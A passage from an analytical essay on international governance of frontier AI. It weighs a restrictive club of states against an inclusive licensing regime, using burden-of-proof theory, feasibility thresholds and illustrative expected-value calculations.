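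By this test American membership doesn't look impossible, partly because Trump's stated objection is economic. Frudd quotes him as being open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A government that refuses for that reason might accept if the expected loss were smaller or if somebody offered it enough in return.

A government's own fear of disaster can also reduce what other countries must offer it to join. Suppose a power values staying out of a regime at 100 and joining at 70. Other countries would have to offer it more than 30 to bring it in. Then an incident persuades it that continuing to race alone carries a one-in-five chance of a disaster that would leave it with nothing, and that joining would avoid this risk. Staying out is now worth 80 to it, so an offer of a little more than 10 is enough. Market access that was not enough before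 the incident could be enough afterwards.

The incentives test is too easy to pass. Presumably some sum of money or some threat would make any government sign anything, but that doesn't mean anyone can produce it. In practice, we have to ask about incentives that someone is able to offer. Macron's idea of making market access conditional is one candidate, and the EU's market is large enough for American companies to care about. The threats MacAskill lists, such as withholding lithography machines, are others, though he thinks many of them are unlikely today.

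If an offer from Europe, Japan and South Korea together could bring the United States into an inclusive regime, then the regime looks unrealistic partly because those countries have not made the offer. They could reply that a threat serious enough to work would also risk their alliances, which is a fair reason for caution.

### The same sentence as an excuse and as advice

Carey argued in 2025 that people use claims about feasibility for several purposes. For example, whether it is reasonable to say "The United States won't join" depends on who says it and what they are using the claim for.

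When American officials defend a restrictive club by saying that an inclusive regime is infeasible, they are presenting their own government's decision not to join as a fact they can't change. A landlord who refuses to mend the roof can't tell his tenants that a dry flat is infeasible. He may have a good reason for refusing, but then he should give it. The same applies to China if it praises UN leadership and then turns inspectors away.

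MacAskill, by contrast, doesn't control American policy, so his claim that Washington would not accept an equal vote is a forecast, and it may well be right. But his plan would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes largely because it would refuse anything less. If American negotiators then defended that share by saying that a more equal regime was never feasible, they would be using their own refusal as the justification. Their bargaining power explains why they would get the votes, but people affected by the club could still object to the result.

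The Netherlands, another of his proposed founders, has a better excuse. It can't make the United States join anything, so it can truthfully say that American refusal stood in the way. But the strength of that excuse depends on how hard the Dutch government tried. The excuse would be weak if the government controlled the supply of the machines Washington most wanted and never asked for wider membership in exchange.

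Kenya has to decide what to do whoever is to blame. A Kenyan minister would be reckless to leave the country's banks unprotected on the theory that an inclusive regime would make them safe. She should plan on the assumption that Washington and Beijing will probably stay out. Kenya already does something like this, having signed up to WAICO and endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call. It could also share chips with other African states. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants purchase contracts to give her government the right to switch off an AI system it has bought. A small country could ask for that without waiting for a treaty.

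Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, the best person to review a certain book, who would never finish the review if he agreed to write it. He ought to agree and then write it, but an editor who knows him should ask somebody else. Her decision doesn't excuse the professor, who can't later claim that he couldn't have written the review. In the same way, the minister can sensibly plan for the powers to refuse, but the powers can't cite their refusal as proof that joining was infeasible.

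If every smaller state plans as though the powers will never join, however, refusing becomes easier for the powers, which makes the assumption more likely to come true. A treaty that takes effect only when particular countries have ratified it can limit this problem. Smaller states can sign it at little risk, and a later American or Chinese government can still join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 works this way. It has never entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States, have not. Its monitoring stations operate anyway. That is a modest achievement after thirty years, and a treaty on AI might not have that long to wait.

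### Voters and rivals

The best objection to this argument is that an American president may want to join a regime and be unable to bring the country into it. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. President Clinton signed the nuclear test-ban treaty and asked the Senate to approve it, but in 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48. He tried and failed, so by Estlund's test he may have been unable to bring the country into the treaty.

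Whether this counts as an excuse depends on who is using it. Clinton could say that senators stopped him, because their unwillingness was not his own. The United States can't say that, because the Senate is part of it, and other countries are entitled to treat the Senate's decision as an American decision, just as they would if the president had made it alone. Even a president can use the excuse only after trying. Asking the Senate can be worthwhile, since it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but Trump has not asked it for anything of this kind on AI.

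Voters constrain a government less tightly than a senate vote does. A leader who signs an unpopular agreement may lose the next election, but leaders take that risk when they think the agreement matters enough. This part of the objection therefore needs evidence that voters would punish membership. It also applies to only one of the two powers, since Xi Jinping doesn't face a competitive national election.

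Rivalry is a more serious obstacle. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that the United States must stay ahead. If they are right, a country that accepted limits while its rival carried on could lose a great deal. Each government can then sincerely say that it would accept limits if the other did. This is a good reason not to accept limits alone, but a much weaker reason to refuse a regime that would start only once both had joined.

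The remaining fear is that the other side would join and cheat. How strong that fear should be depends on how well inspection works, and Harack and colleagues thought that reliable checks on data centres still needed years of work. Until those checks exist, a government has a respectable reason to refuse deep limits on its own training. It could still join, but joining would be dangerous. That danger should lower our estimate of how well an inclusive regime would perform, and of how well a club would perform if it depends on a promise from China.

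Fear of cheating also doesn't justify refusing to fund research on inspection methods. Either government could develop these methods without slowing any training runs, and could start before deciding whether to join. A government that says it can't trust its rival, but won't fund the tools that would let it check, helps prolong the problem it objects to.

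## Who must prove that an inclusive regime is realistic or unrealistic?

No body open to nearly all states has ever controlled frontier AI, so there is little direct evidence about whether one could. When a critic of the five-state club says that a licensing agency open to everyone would be better, and the club's defender calls that unrealistic, each tends to ask the other for proof. If neither can produce much, whoever has the burden of proof loses, even if nobody has explained why that person should have it.

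### What a burden of proof contains

Argumentation theorists often write a burden of proof as a triple, $\langle A, P, S\rangle$. A is the arguer who has the burden, P is the claim they must support, and S is the standard their support must meet. In a criminal trial, A is the prosecutor, P is the claim that the accused committed the crime, and S is proof beyond reasonable doubt.

"You have to prove that it's realistic" specifies only A, the person who must do the proving. P, the claim to be proved, could be that an inclusive regime is possible, that it is likely within ten years, or that it would work once it existed. S, the standard of proof, could be anything from a coherent story to overwhelming evidence. A critic who has shown that a licensing agency is possible may think she has finished, while her opponent still expects her to show that it is likely.

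Godden and Wells (2022), in *Burdens of Proposing*, apply the triple to groups that are deciding what to do. They separate proposing ("we could do this") from recommending ("we should do this"). A proposer must show, if challenged, that the option is possible. A recommender must also show that the group should choose it, and must answer anyone who asks why it is better than a rival. The objection that a better option exists therefore refutes a recommendation but not a proposal. Godden and Wells disagree here with theorists who, following Douglas Walton, concluded that nobody in such a discussion has a burden of proof because people are only putting options on the table.

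They count four senses in which an option must be possible:

- worldly: nature and existing technology allow it;
- deontic: the group is permitted to do it;
- instrumental: it would solve the group's problem;
- practical: the group has the time and resources.

Godden and Wells's main example is a group at a conference choosing a restaurant. Sheldon suggests one that is always full. When Katie objects, he says he booked its party room the night before, so he has removed the obstacle himself. David suggests the faculty club, which the group believes will turn them away because they aren't members. Another colleague happens to be a member and can sign everyone in. But Godden and Wells still fault David, because for all he knew he was suggesting something impossible. Jean avoids this criticism by saying that the group could go to the Italian place if it weren't so far away.

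Inspectors can't yet reliably verify what data centres are doing, so someone who proposes a licensing agency today should, like Jean, say only that states could have one if the inspections worked. Governments can also do what Sheldon did, by paying for the research that would remove the obstacle.

A critic who uses the inclusive regime as the comparison case must do more than propose it. Under the comparative-benefit condition, she must claim that it is feasible and would do significantly better than the club. She doesn't have to show that it is the best arrangement, or that states should found it immediately. Once somebody has described an inclusive agency that counts as possible, anyone who recommends the club must explain why states should found the club rather than the agency.

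### Having evidence and having to produce it

In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue that people assign unequal burdens of proof far too freely. When a discussion aims at truth, they say, everyone should normally give reasons for their claims. Unequal burdens make sense when a practice has some other main aim, or in special cases where the inequality itself helps to uncover the truth. Criminal courts, for example, put protecting people's rights ahead of finding out what happened. A New Zealand judge dismissed a cannabis charge because the search was illegal, even though police had found the drug in the man's pocket.

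In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) argue that the phrase "burden of proof" covers two different duties. An attitudinal burden is a duty to have enough evidence for what you believe, while a dialectical burden is a duty to produce evidence at a particular point in a discussion.

If people only want the truth, their attitudinal burdens, meaning the standards of evidence for their beliefs, are always equal. Evidence that makes a regime more likely to be feasible makes it less likely to be infeasible by the same amount, so neither belief can have a stricter standard. Dialectical burdens, meaning the duties to defend a position in debate, are often unequal because nobody has time to argue for everything. Aijaz and colleagues say that the challenger should usually argue first when a claim is already well supported, and the claimant should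 when the claim is outlandish. When one side has the evidence, it should share it.

Whether China would accept inspectors is a question of fact, so an American official, a Chinese diplomat and a Kenyan minister should all require the same standard of evidence for an answer, whatever each of them hopes it is. An unequal standard may be reasonable when deciding whether to found a club, because founding one wrongly and failing to found one wrongly may not be equally bad. It is a mistake to apply that unequal standard to the factual question. "We shouldn't stake everyone's safety on an inclusive regime" may be good advice, but it doesn't show that the regime is infeasible.

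### Four rules that give different answers

**Whoever wants change must prove the case for it.** In 1828, Richard Whately compared a presumption in favour of a view to a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning that the view stands until somebody gives a good enough reason to reject it. Existing institutions have at least survived, while untried ones may fail in ways nobody predicted. A society that reopened every question every year would also get little done.

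But neither the club nor the inclusive regime exists, so under this rule supporters of each have to justify it against the present mixture of national rules and company policies. Once the club existed, both the rule and transition costs would favour it simply because its founders had moved first.

Dare and Kingsbury give a medical example of what can go wrong. In the early 1980s doctors believed excess stomach acid caused ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found evidence that a bacterium was responsible. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of the 67 submissions to its 1983 meeting, and Marshall's report was one of them. A trial in 1988 confirmed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

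According to Dare and Kingsbury, an accepted theory often has less left to prove because researchers have already done the work, not because it has a lower standard to meet. Nobody has done that work for a frontier AI club. Dare and Kingsbury also report that the cautious doctors have been defended on the grounds that the old treatment was safe and healed about 95 per cent of ulcers. Hardly anyone who proposes a club or an inclusive regime thinks the present AI race is that safe.

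**Anyone who claims that an inclusive regime is impossible must prove it.** The philosopher Bill Lycan, whom Aijaz and colleagues quote, holds that someone who calls a thing impossible when it isn't obviously so "owes us an argument". That argument would have to rule out every design, because a single workable one would show that an inclusive regime is possible. MacAskill's worry about a deadlocked Security Council, for example, applies only to designs that depend on the Council.

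This rule helps the critic less than it seems to. People who call an inclusive regime unrealistic usually mean that it is very unlikely, but Lycan's rule is about impossibility. Aijaz and colleagues add that the rule could mean two things. As an attitudinal burden, it would let people believe without evidence that something is possible, which they call very controversial. As a dialectical burden, it only means that supporters needn't say more until somebody gives them a reason to. The American vote against the UN's scientific panel is such a reason, so supporters now have to say more.

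Proponents of an inclusive regime may not have to say much in its defense. Aijaz and colleagues think that someone who makes a surprising claim can equalize the burdens of proof by explaining why the claim deserves attention, without proving it. Proponents can cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a reason to consider that nearly all states might accept equal rules and foreign inspectors.

**Whoever imposes unequal rights must prove that nothing less restrictive would work.** This rule resembles the presumption of innocence. The club would deny most of the world something its members kept, without their consent. If its founders were wrong about the alternatives, the people they excluded would suffer for the mistake. It seems fair to make those who benefit from an unequal arrangement justify it.

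A defender might reply that no state has a right to build frontier AI, just as no householder has a right to build a reactor. But then the members have no such right either, and they still owe an explanation for letting themselves build it. A better objection is that a mistake about who may train frontier AI might do unlimited harm. Courts can accept freeing a hundred guilty people to spare one innocent person because the harm a hundred burglars can do is limited.

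The rule also demands something nobody can deliver. The list of less restrictive arrangements has no end, because someone can always invent another.

**Whoever risks catastrophe must prove that it is safe.** In Dare and Kingsbury's example, a handyman's ladder is too short to reach the gutters, and the householder offers his own. The householder has to show that his ladder is safe, and nobody has to show that it isn't. Aijaz and colleagues explain this by the difference in what the two mistakes would cost. If clean gutters are worth *b*, a fall costs *c*, and *p* is the probability that the ladder is safe, the handyman should climb only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

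$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Suppose a man values clean gutters at 1 and a fall at −999. He should climb only if he is more than 99.9 per cent sure that he won't fall, and he needs no evidence to justify staying on the ground.

People who favour a restrictive club want to be nearly certain that an inclusive regime is safe before trying it, because a leak could never be undone. That would be a strong argument if the club were safe. But the club could also end in catastrophe, through a race with the states it excluded or through its members' lasting domination of everyone else.

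Aijaz and colleagues contrast the ladder with a driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road. A wrong turn is equally bad either way, so she should demand no more evidence for going left than for going right. The choice between the club and the inclusive regime is more like the fork than the ladder, although the two possible mistakes may not be exactly equally bad. The catastrophe rule most clearly supports a global halt, if a halt is available and safe.

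For the decision to found a club, the unequal-rights rule seems to me[...]

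## How should a better but less likely regime be weighed against a likelier one?

After arguing about the burden of proof, two people might agree that an inclusive regime would be better than a restrictive club, and that states are less likely to create the inclusive regime. They can still disagree about what follows, because one may be asking which regime a government should try for, and the other whether an existing club is legitimate.

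A government choosing what to try for should weight the value of each outcome by its probability. But under Buchanan and Keohane's comparative-benefit condition, probability matters only in deciding whether an alternative is feasible, and an infeasible alternative doesn't count, however good it would be. So a diplomat could sensibly spend this year negotiating a restrictive regime because it is likelier, and still think, once it was running, that outsiders had good grounds to challenge it because a better, inclusive regime was feasible.

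### Which regime to try for

Suppose an inclusive regime that works is worth 100, a club that works is worth 60, and failing to get either is worth 20. These scores are invented, and they treat the world as one group. Suppose also that an attempt to found the club would succeed with probability 0.6. The attempt is then worth

$$0.6 \times 60 + 0.4 \times 20 = 44$$

An attempt at the inclusive regime that succeeds with probability *q* has an expected value of 100*q* + 20(1 − *q*), which exceeds 44 when *q* is above 0.3. On these numbers, the inclusive regime is better to attempt even if it is only a little more than half as likely to succeed as the restrictive one.

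That calculation assumes that failed talks leave nothing behind. In practice, states that couldn't agree on equal terms might still form a club afterwards. If they had an even chance of doing so, a failed inclusive attempt would be worth 40, halfway between 60 and 20. The general rule is

$$q > \frac{E - F}{V - F}$$

where *E* is the value of trying for the club (44), *V* is the value of the inclusive regime (100), and *F* is the value of whatever remains if the inclusive attempt fails. With *F* at 40, the threshold is 4/60, or about 0.07.

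Delay pushes the threshold back up, because while 190 governments negotiate, a country outside the talks could catch up or the chip suppliers could lose their hold on the market.

| What a failed inclusive attempt leaves | Value | Chance of success the attempt needs |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of the club | 40 | 0.07 |
| A one-in-four chance of the club | 30 | 0.20 |
| No chance of the club | 20 | 0.30 |
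| No chance of the club, and a worse race because of the lost time | 10 | 0.38 |

The dispute therefore depends at least as much on how the talks would fail as on whether they would. A short negotiation with a fixed deadline does little harm if it fails, but five years of talks with no restraints in place could do enough harm to outweigh the inclusive regime's better prospects.

States could negotiate for the inclusive regime and keep a club ready as a fallback, but the fallback would change how they bargain. In the scores given near the start, the five members of a club got 60 from it and 55 from an inclusive regime. If they knew the club was waiting, they would do slightly better by letting the wider talks collapse. Other states would want the talks to succeed and would make concessions to avoid being shut out. A fallback might therefore raise or lower the chance of agreement, and it would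 almost certainly make the agreed terms worse for outsiders.

Founders and outsiders can agree on the facts and still disagree about which regime to attempt, because they score the outcomes differently. Suppose the club's chance of success is still 0.6 and failure means a race. On the earlier scores, the five members, who score the race at 30, should prefer an inclusive attempt only if its chance of success is above 72 per cent. Everybody else should prefer it if that chance is above 27 per cent. If both groups put the chance at 50 per cent, they will recommend opposite policies, and each may suspect the other of forecasting badly.

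The club's 0.6 chance of success also needs defending, since a club has to get its founders to agree and then keep outsiders from racing. People who call the inclusive regime a long shot rarely estimate the club's chances. If the club's chance were 0.3, trying for it would be worth 32, and the inclusive attempt would need only a 0.15 chance even if its failure left nothing to fall back on. If the club's chance were 0.9, the inclusive attempt would need 0.45.

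Expected value also hides how bad failure could be. If an inclusive regime formed and then failed catastrophically, for instance because a member stole the weights, that outcome might deserve a score of 0 instead of 20. The threshold would then be 0.44. A club that collapsed because an excluded power attacked it might also deserve a 0. Lawford-Smith keeps feasibility, desirability and risk separate for this reason, and warns that considering only the first two will sometimes give the wrong answer. She accepts that an unlikely outcome can be worth pursuing if it would be very good.

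### Whose reluctance counts when judging a club

A government's reluctance to join a regime doesn't prove that it can't, as the chicken dance example showed. Wiens (2012), in *Demands of Justice, Feasible Alternatives, and the Need for Causal Analysis*, applies a similar rule to reforms of international institutions, and adds that we should assume the agent is willing to bear the morally required burdens. He doesn't assume that everyone is willing, because that would presuppose that they comply with the theory we are testing.

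In the earlier example, a Dutch diplomat deciding which regime to pursue should therefore use the 3 per cent chance that Washington joins. Someone judging Washington's part in a club should use the 60 per cent chance that it would succeed if it tried. So the inclusive regime could be too unlikely for almost any other country to pursue and still be feasible enough to count against the country whose refusal makes it unlikely.

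Founding a club can make wider membership more feasible in one respect. Lawford-Smith notes that an organised group has the option of adding members, so nine founders with a treaty and a voting rule could admit 190 states, which nobody can do today. But the founders would then have a lead that they could lose by admitting others.

What they would lose is a transition cost, and it is easy to count it twice, once as a cost and again as a reason to think the change less feasible. Lawford-Smith denies that difficulty makes something less feasible. Betting all your money on black at a casino is easy, but the chance of doubling it is slightly less than even. Staging your wife's favourite opera to save your marriage might take all your time and savings and still be feasible. Likewise, the expense of opening the club lowers feasibility only if it makes the attempt likelier to fail.

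Part of the transition cost is the risk that a failed attempt to open the club will destroy it. If failure left the club intact, any chance of success would justify trying, ignoring the diplomats' time. Suppose instead that a failed attempt had a one-in-five chance of destroying the club and restarting the race. If the club is valued at 60, the inclusive regime at 100 and the race at 20, an attempt would need about a 17 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile. That is lower than the 30 per cent needed before any club existed, because the founders now have the club to fall back on. If a failed attempt had a one-in-two chance of destroying the club, the required chance of success would rise to 33 per cent.

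### Three places to set the bar

How likely must an alternative be, supposing the club's members tried, before it counts as feasible?

The lowest bar is to count any regime that has a real possibility of coming about. Nobody could then dismiss a very good arrangement merely by calling it unlikely, but almost everything would pass. In an example of Lawford-Smith's, grapes will rot unless somebody picks a whole vineyard in time. A fruit-pickers' union could do it. If we are reluctant to say that one person working alone has exactly zero chance, this bar puts her in the same class as the union, even though she would almost certainly fail. The critic's own regime would also fall short, since someone could always describe a still better one with a one-in-a-million chance.

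A second option is to set a minimum probability of success and exclude any regime that falls below it. *Feasibility* (2016), an Oxford working paper, quotes Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood's definition of feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". Applying that definition as a fixed minimum means choosing a number for "reasonable", and any number produces odd results near the cutoff. With a minimum of 25 per cent, a regime worth 100 with a 24 per cent chance would be excluded, while one worth 75 with a 26 per cent chance would count. A fixed minimum also takes no account of what people lose if they settle for the club, which seems wrong when the loss could include a say in the most important technology of the century.

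The bar could instead fall as the gain rises. Let *m* be the smallest gain that would count as significant if it were certain, *C* the value of the club and *V* the value of the alternative. The alternative counts if its chance is at least

$$\frac{m}{V - C}$$

If *m* is 5 and the club is worth 60, an alternative worth 100 needs a chance of 12.5 per cent, one worth 80 needs 25 per cent, and one worth 65 would have to be certain.

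Buchanan and Keohane offer some support for this when they remark that how much we expect of an institution should depend on how valuable its benefits are and on whether it has acceptable, feasible alternatives. They would tolerate a lack of integrity in an institution that gave important protection to basic human rights when the alternatives were worse, but they wouldn't excuse human rights abuses by an institution that only freed trade gradually. However, these examples concern which faults to tolerate in a valuable institution. They don't show that a huge promised gain can make up for poor odds.

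The sliding bar is flawed because it rewards exaggeration. An enthusiast who scores her regime at 5,060 can meet it with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The bar also merges two tests that Buchanan and Keohane keep separate, significant benefit and feasibility. This brings back much of the expected-value reasoning that was suited to choosing which regime to pursue.

The least bad option is probably a sliding bar with a floor. The better a regime would be, the less likely it has to be, but a regime with less than, say, one chance in twenty doesn't count, however good it is. The floor is arbitrary too, but it excludes only alternatives that hardly anybody would plan around. The bar for judging a restrictive regime can also differ from the one a government uses when choosing what to try for. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) opposes reducing judgements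 of feasibility to a single function.

Buchanan and Keohane say that calling an institution legitimate but flawed directs critics towards reforming it instead of rejecting it, which would apply to a club that passes the bar. They also say that persistently refusing to make large, available improvements counts against an institution indirectly, because it suggests that those in charge are grossly incompetent or not serious about the benefits they promised. A club could therefore start with a decent claim to rule and weaken that claim each year it declined to open up.

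### Designs between the club and the UN

MacAskill compares his club with a "UN-led global project", and that is the widest alternative he considers. At least three designs lie between them.

The mildest option is a club with published entry criteria. MacAskill's draft treaty is already close to this. Rejecting an applicant who is willing to invest and follow the rules would be a major decision, requiring two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Otherwise the applicant would be admitted, so the United States could not keep anyone out by itself. But it would keep its majority no matter how many newcomers bought in. Published criteria would protect applicants from some arbitrary treatment but give them little influence.

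A second design would give every member state an equal vote on safety rules while a few people at a few sites handled the weights. This is a fairly small change to MacAskill's plan. His rules already let four of the nine founders block a deployment, so he must think the United States would accept being blocked by its allies. The club could also require approval from a majority of all member states. The United States would keep every veto it has in his draft, and other countries would gain one. Deadlock would become more likely, and the founders would need to agree in advance on what counts as a safety rule. Otherwise they could avoid the vote by reclassifying a deployment as "commercial" whenever they expected to lose.

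The third is a licensing agency that a few states start and any state may join on the same terms. It would be inclusive from its first day, even with nine members.

The invented figures below apply the bars to all four. The chances assume that the club's members genuinely try.

| Alternative to the club | Value if it works | Chance of success | Passes a fixed minimum of 0.25? | Passes the sliding bar? |
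|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN-led project | 100 | 0.05 | No | No (needs 0.125) |
| Licensing agency begun by a few, open to all | 90 | 0.20 | No | Yes (needs 0.17) |
| Club with equal votes on safety | 80 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes (needs 0.25) |
| Club with published entry criteria | 65 | 0.80 | Yes, though the gain is small | No (needs 1) |

All four pass if any real possibility is enough. With other figures, the middle rows could easily fail. Still, the pattern seems realistic. A full UN project is attractive but unlikely, published criteria are easy to achieve but change little, and the serious rivals to a club fall in between.

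Those middle designs are also the fairer comparison. The comparative-benefit condition requires only one alternative that passes every test, so defending the club takes more than showing that it is better than the UN-led project, the weakest alternative. MacAskill's reasons for preferring the club are objections to that project, and they have little force against an agency that starts small and doesn't answer to the Security Council.

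Which middle design suits the comparison depends on the club. MacAskill thinks most of the gains from an international project come from its monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A licensing agency would help guard against dictatorship but would leave several developers competing, so he could fairly object that it serves a different purpose. A club with equal votes on safety serves both purposes, so his project should be compared with that. The open licensing agency is the closer match for the coalitions O'Keefe and Amodei want, whose members control chips and regulate their own developers.

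The critic may choose which rival regime to propose, even if a defender of the restrictive one objects that she is choosing whichever is convenient. But she has to keep to her choice, so she can't claim both the likelihood of a modest design and the benefits of an ambitious one. If she says that a licensing agency is feasible because nine states could start it, she must also admit that an agency with nine members doesn't yet represent anybody else, and that its poor members may never get a licence they can afford to use.

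Specific designs also allow the kind of argument that Wiens demands. He thinks philosophers who propose institutional reforms usually leave out the causes of the present situation. In his view, showing that a reform is feasible requires explaining what produces the present situation, what would bring about the reform, and how these would affect one another. "A UN-led project" is too vague for that. For a licensing agency, the explanation can be fairly definite. States would seek certificates in order to buy chips, and would stop seeking them if exporters refused to sell to certified states that the exporters disliked.

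### The promise to open

Critics of clubs can answer some of this by pointing out that a regime designed to open later may never open, in which case the comparison is between two clubs.

The reply has little force against an agency that offers equal terms from the start, because the tenth state to apply would get the same terms as the first nine. It has much more force against a club that promises to share power later. If the closed club is worth 60, the opened one is worth 100, and the promise has an even chance of being kept, the club is worth 80. If the chance is one in ten, the club is worth 64, which is within the margin that counted as insignificant under the sliding bar. Defenders who count a future opening among the club's merits have to discount it by the chance that circumstances will prevent it.

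One way to estimate how likely the better regime is is to ask what happens if the founders do nothing. Under MacAskill's draft, inaction lets a willing applicant in, which is a real safeguard. But inaction works against the larger promise of a permanent arrangement. The deadline for that arrangement can fall as late as five years after AGI, and the draft has no rule for what happens if the talks fail, so the founders could carry on with the existing one. The late deadline may also weaken other countries' bargaining position. Before AGI they can offer chips, engineers and markets, but five years afterwards the club may need none of these. Intelsat's founders kept a similar promise, but they expected the American lead to shrink.

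A better clause would transfer power automatically. If the founders' votes fell by one percentage point a year and went to other member states, MacAskill's nine founders would begin with 67 per cent, just over the two thirds needed to amend the treaty. After one transfer they would have 66 per cent and could no longer cancel the schedule by themselves, provided that other countries held all the remaining votes. The schedule would be most vulnerable in the first year, when the founders could still cancel it. No schedule would stop a government from breaking the treaty and seizing the data centres on its soil, and half the data centres would be in the United States.

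Breaking the promise would at least make the club somewhat less legitimate by Buchanan and Keohane's integrity criterion. They cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A club that waived its entry criteria for friends but enforced them against everyone else would have the same defect. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind an institution, which would give the club's members a regular occasion to ask why it was still closed. But a loss of legitimacy hurts only an institution that needs other people's cooperation, and a club with a large enough lead might not need it.

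Outsiders can judge whether the founders are serious before the deadline arrives. Wiens, drawing on Pablo Gilabert, describes a "dynamic duty" to do what we can now to make a currently infeasible reform feasible later. Founders who say that equal terms must wait for better inspections can fund research on inspections this year. They can also publish their entry criteria and sell chips to the first country that meets them, even if they dislike it. If they have done none of this after two years, outsiders should lower their estimate of the chance that the club will ever open, and judge it as a closed one.
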